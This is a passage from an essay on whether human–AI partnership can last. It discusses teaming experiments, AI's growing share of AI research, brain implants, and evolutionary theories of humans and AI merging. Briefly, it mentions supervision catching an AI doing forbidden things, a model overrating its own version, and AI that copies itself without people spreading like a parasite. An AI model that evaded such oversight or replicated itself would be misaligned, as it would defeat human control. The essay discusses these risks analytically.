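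Guo and colleagues also argue that above a certain correlation, no method that relies on the partners' confidence can outperform the better partner. Their formula for that threshold is reliable only for partners who do little better than guessing, so it is of little use for experts. It also does not cover conversations in which a person and an AI reach an answer that neither would have found alone. The arithmetic does show that a much weaker partner can remain useful by making different mistakes. People may therefore still contribute after AI becomes better on average, though their contribution will shrink if AI stops making the mistakes that they can catch.

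The experiments also measure performance on tasks where researchers know the right answer or can score the result. A hospital may keep a doctor in charge because patients want someone who is answerable for the decision, even if she lowers the average score slightly. And most of the studies are too short to show whether people who rely on AI lose the skill they would need to check it.

### AI's share of AI research

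The work of improving AI matters most for how long the partnership lasts, because success there also makes AI better at everything else. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

People still supervised the 26% of the work that Claude led. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and a model might overrate the contribution of another version of itself. The percentage doesn't measure how important each part of the work was, either. For example, a researcher may spend one afternoon choosing what to study, and that choice may determine what a thousand agents do for a month.

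If the odds kept rising as they did between February and August, the share would go from 26% to 99% within another ten months, according to the formula for one type replacing another. Two measurements are too few to establish a curve, and the remaining tasks are presumably the hardest to hand over. But even a much slower rise would leave Anthropic's researchers mostly checking work they had not led, the role in which people were least useful in the experiments.

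Supervision also serves a safety purpose, which those experiments did not test. A person who adds nothing to the quality of a research project may still notice that an AI system is doing something its makers would forbid. This gives companies a reason to keep people involved even when they no longer improve the results, but supervision slows a company that is racing its competitors.

### Brain–computer interfaces

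Some technologists hope to keep people in the partnership by connecting brains directly to computers. Elon Musk founded Neuralink in 2016 with this long-term aim, and has often said that people communicate with machines too slowly to keep up with AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that merging with machines was probably the best outcome people could hope for, because two species that both wanted to dominate would come into conflict. He later co-founded Merge Labs, which launched in January 2026 with about $250 million. It hopes to connect to neurons using ultrasound and designed molecules instead of electrodes in the brain.

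Today's brain implants serve a more modest and worthwhile purpose. Neuralink's device records from the part of the brain that controls movement, so paralysed people can move a cursor by intending to move. The company said in January 2026 that 21 people had joined its trials. Including patients of other companies and universities, the worldwide total is probably still in the hundreds.

Neuralink's first patient reached about 8 bits a second in a test of clicking on squares in a grid. Other research groups have turned brain signals into speech, in one case at 62 words a minute. Written English carries about one bit of new information per letter, because readers can guess so much of it. At that rate, 62 words a minute is roughly 5 bits a second, and a fast typist at 120 words a minute reaches about 10. These devices can restore a great deal to someone who cannot speak or move, but they do not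 yet give a healthy person a faster connection than typing does.

Better electrodes might not help much. In the 2025 article "The Unbearable Slowness of Being", the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that people think and act at about 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing, playing video games and solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded. The senses take in about a billion bits a second, and the brain discards nearly all of it. If they are right, the limit is how fast people think, and a faster connection out of the brain would transmit little more. Other neuroscientists object that the estimate counts only what people deliberately choose, and that controlling a body takes far more information.

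Sending information into the brain faces a similar limit. The eyes already send it roughly ten million bits a second, much more than any implant does, but people still can't read a page in a hundredth of a second.

Suppose a person needs 60 seconds to judge a plan and 10 seconds to tell the AI what she thinks, and the AI needs one second to revise it. A perfect link between them would remove only the 10 seconds, cutting the total from 71 seconds to 61. Licklider noticed the same mismatch in speed in 1960, when he wrote that a large computer was too fast and too costly to work with one person at a time. He proposed that the computer divide its time among many users, which makes good use of the computer but doesn't make any user faster.

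An implant could still help in ways that do not depend on speed. It might let an AI system detect that its user is confused or uneasy before she can say why, and so follow her wishes more closely. The same access would also make her easier to influence.

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, describe both possibilities. They map combinations of people and machines by how capable the AI is, how much the partners exchange, and how much control the person keeps. A robot vacuum cleaner is an instrument, a language model that works as a collaborator is a cooperative partner, and a brain implant that shares in perception and decisions would form an integrated hybrid. The close connection in an integrated hybrid lets a person who stays in control correct errors quickly, but it amplifies errors if her control weakens. They call the result of that weakening a "humanbot", and they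 think isolation or attachment to an endlessly agreeable chatbot can produce one without an implant.

### How partners become one individual

A biological partnership can last when two lineages become so closely joined that they reproduce together and neither can leave, as mitochondria and their host cells did. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey has spent years studying how such joining begins.

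Rainey (2023) describes an experiment in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* in which his laboratory put a mixture of red and green bacteria into each of 60 small wells. Apart from colour, the two types differed only in that the green bacteria grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours the researchers discarded half of the mixtures and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green bacteria had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the mixtures closest to an equal balance, which looked yellow, both types survived.

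The slower partner survived because the researchers selected pairs instead of individual bacteria. The bacteria did nothing for each other, so this protection would presumably have ended with the experiment. But if selection on pairs goes on long enough, Rainey expects it to favour bacteria that help keep the balance themselves. In mathematical models, the partnership can then continue without outside intervention.

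Rainey thinks people and AI could start down the same path quite easily. A law would only have to require that everyone carry a personal AI device and that parents copy the contents of theirs onto their children's. A child would then inherit both genes and an AI system shaped by the family's experience. If some pairs of person and device did better than others and had more children, natural selection would act on the pair. People would gradually come to depend on the device, which would depend on them from the start. Rainey does not recommend this, and he worries that a state or a religious group would tamper with what parents pass on.

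The proposal is consistent as evolutionary theory, but AI changes much faster than human generations pass. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations take almost 900 years. Nobody will be using the same kind of AI in 900 years, or probably even in ten. Children also want the newest system, which they get from a company rather than from their parents. If millions of families use the same few models, there is little variation between families for selection to act on.

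The route of transmission also affects how well the partners treat each other. In 1991 J. J. Bull and colleagues reported an experiment with a virus that infects bacteria. When the virus could pass only from a bacterium to its offspring, it evolved to do less harm, because it could multiply only if its host did. AI that spreads from a company to all its customers does not depend in the same way on any one family having children.

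In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey considers a faster possibility in which the units are businesses. Today's companies compete but do not leave offspring that closely resemble them, which is why Yudkowsky denied that they evolve. AI might change this. A company that stored its routines, knowledge and decision-making methods in an AI system could copy the system to a new site, hire people there and produce a second company much like the first. Market competition would then favour whichever combination of business and AI left the most copies.

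This answers Yudkowsky's objection about poor copying fairly well, but the partnership would be a strange one, because the AI system is passed from one company to the next while each new company recruits its own people. Rainey expects such companies to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the system. The arrangement could last a long time without offering security to any particular person, or even to people in general if machines could eventually do the recruits' jobs.

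### What each side might lose

Rainey and Michael Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, asked what would become of people in a complete union. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, people might supply reproduction and energy while AI became the centre for information. Rainey and Hochberg point to existing signs of such a union, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers. These signs show dependence, but dependence alone does not make two partners a single evolutionary individual. People have depended on crops such as wheat for thousands of years without reproducing as a single unit with them.

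If people and machines did form a union, both would lose independence, as cells did when they became parts of animals. Hochberg says this need not be threatening, because such losses have led to more complex and stable forms of life. They have, but that is little comfort to people, who, unlike skin cells, have plans that the larger whole could frustrate.

In a less reassuring 2026 article, Rainey warns that people could end up in the position of mitochondria, and that having created AI would not protect them. He also mentions a tumour that spreads between dogs when they mate. It began as one dog's own cells and is now a separate lineage that lives at the expense of other dogs. Something that arises within a lineage can therefore become either its partner or its parasite.

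For the union to last, AI systems would also have to lose the ability to copy and maintain themselves without people, or never acquire it. Being useful to people would not bring this about. If AI could reproduce by itself, versions that stayed tied to slow human generations would compete with versions that did not, and the others would spread faster, as the green bacteria did when nobody was selecting for yellow.

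Laws could do some of what Rainey's laboratory did for the red bacteria. Airlines must put two pilots in the cockpit of a large passenger jet even though the autopilot does most of the flying, so no airline can undercut the others by using only one. Governments could also require that people approve medical decisions, court judgements or the release of new AI models. Such a rule protects the human role only where the government that makes it can enforce it. It can also become a formality if the people who sign no longer understand what they are approving, which legal protection would not prevent.
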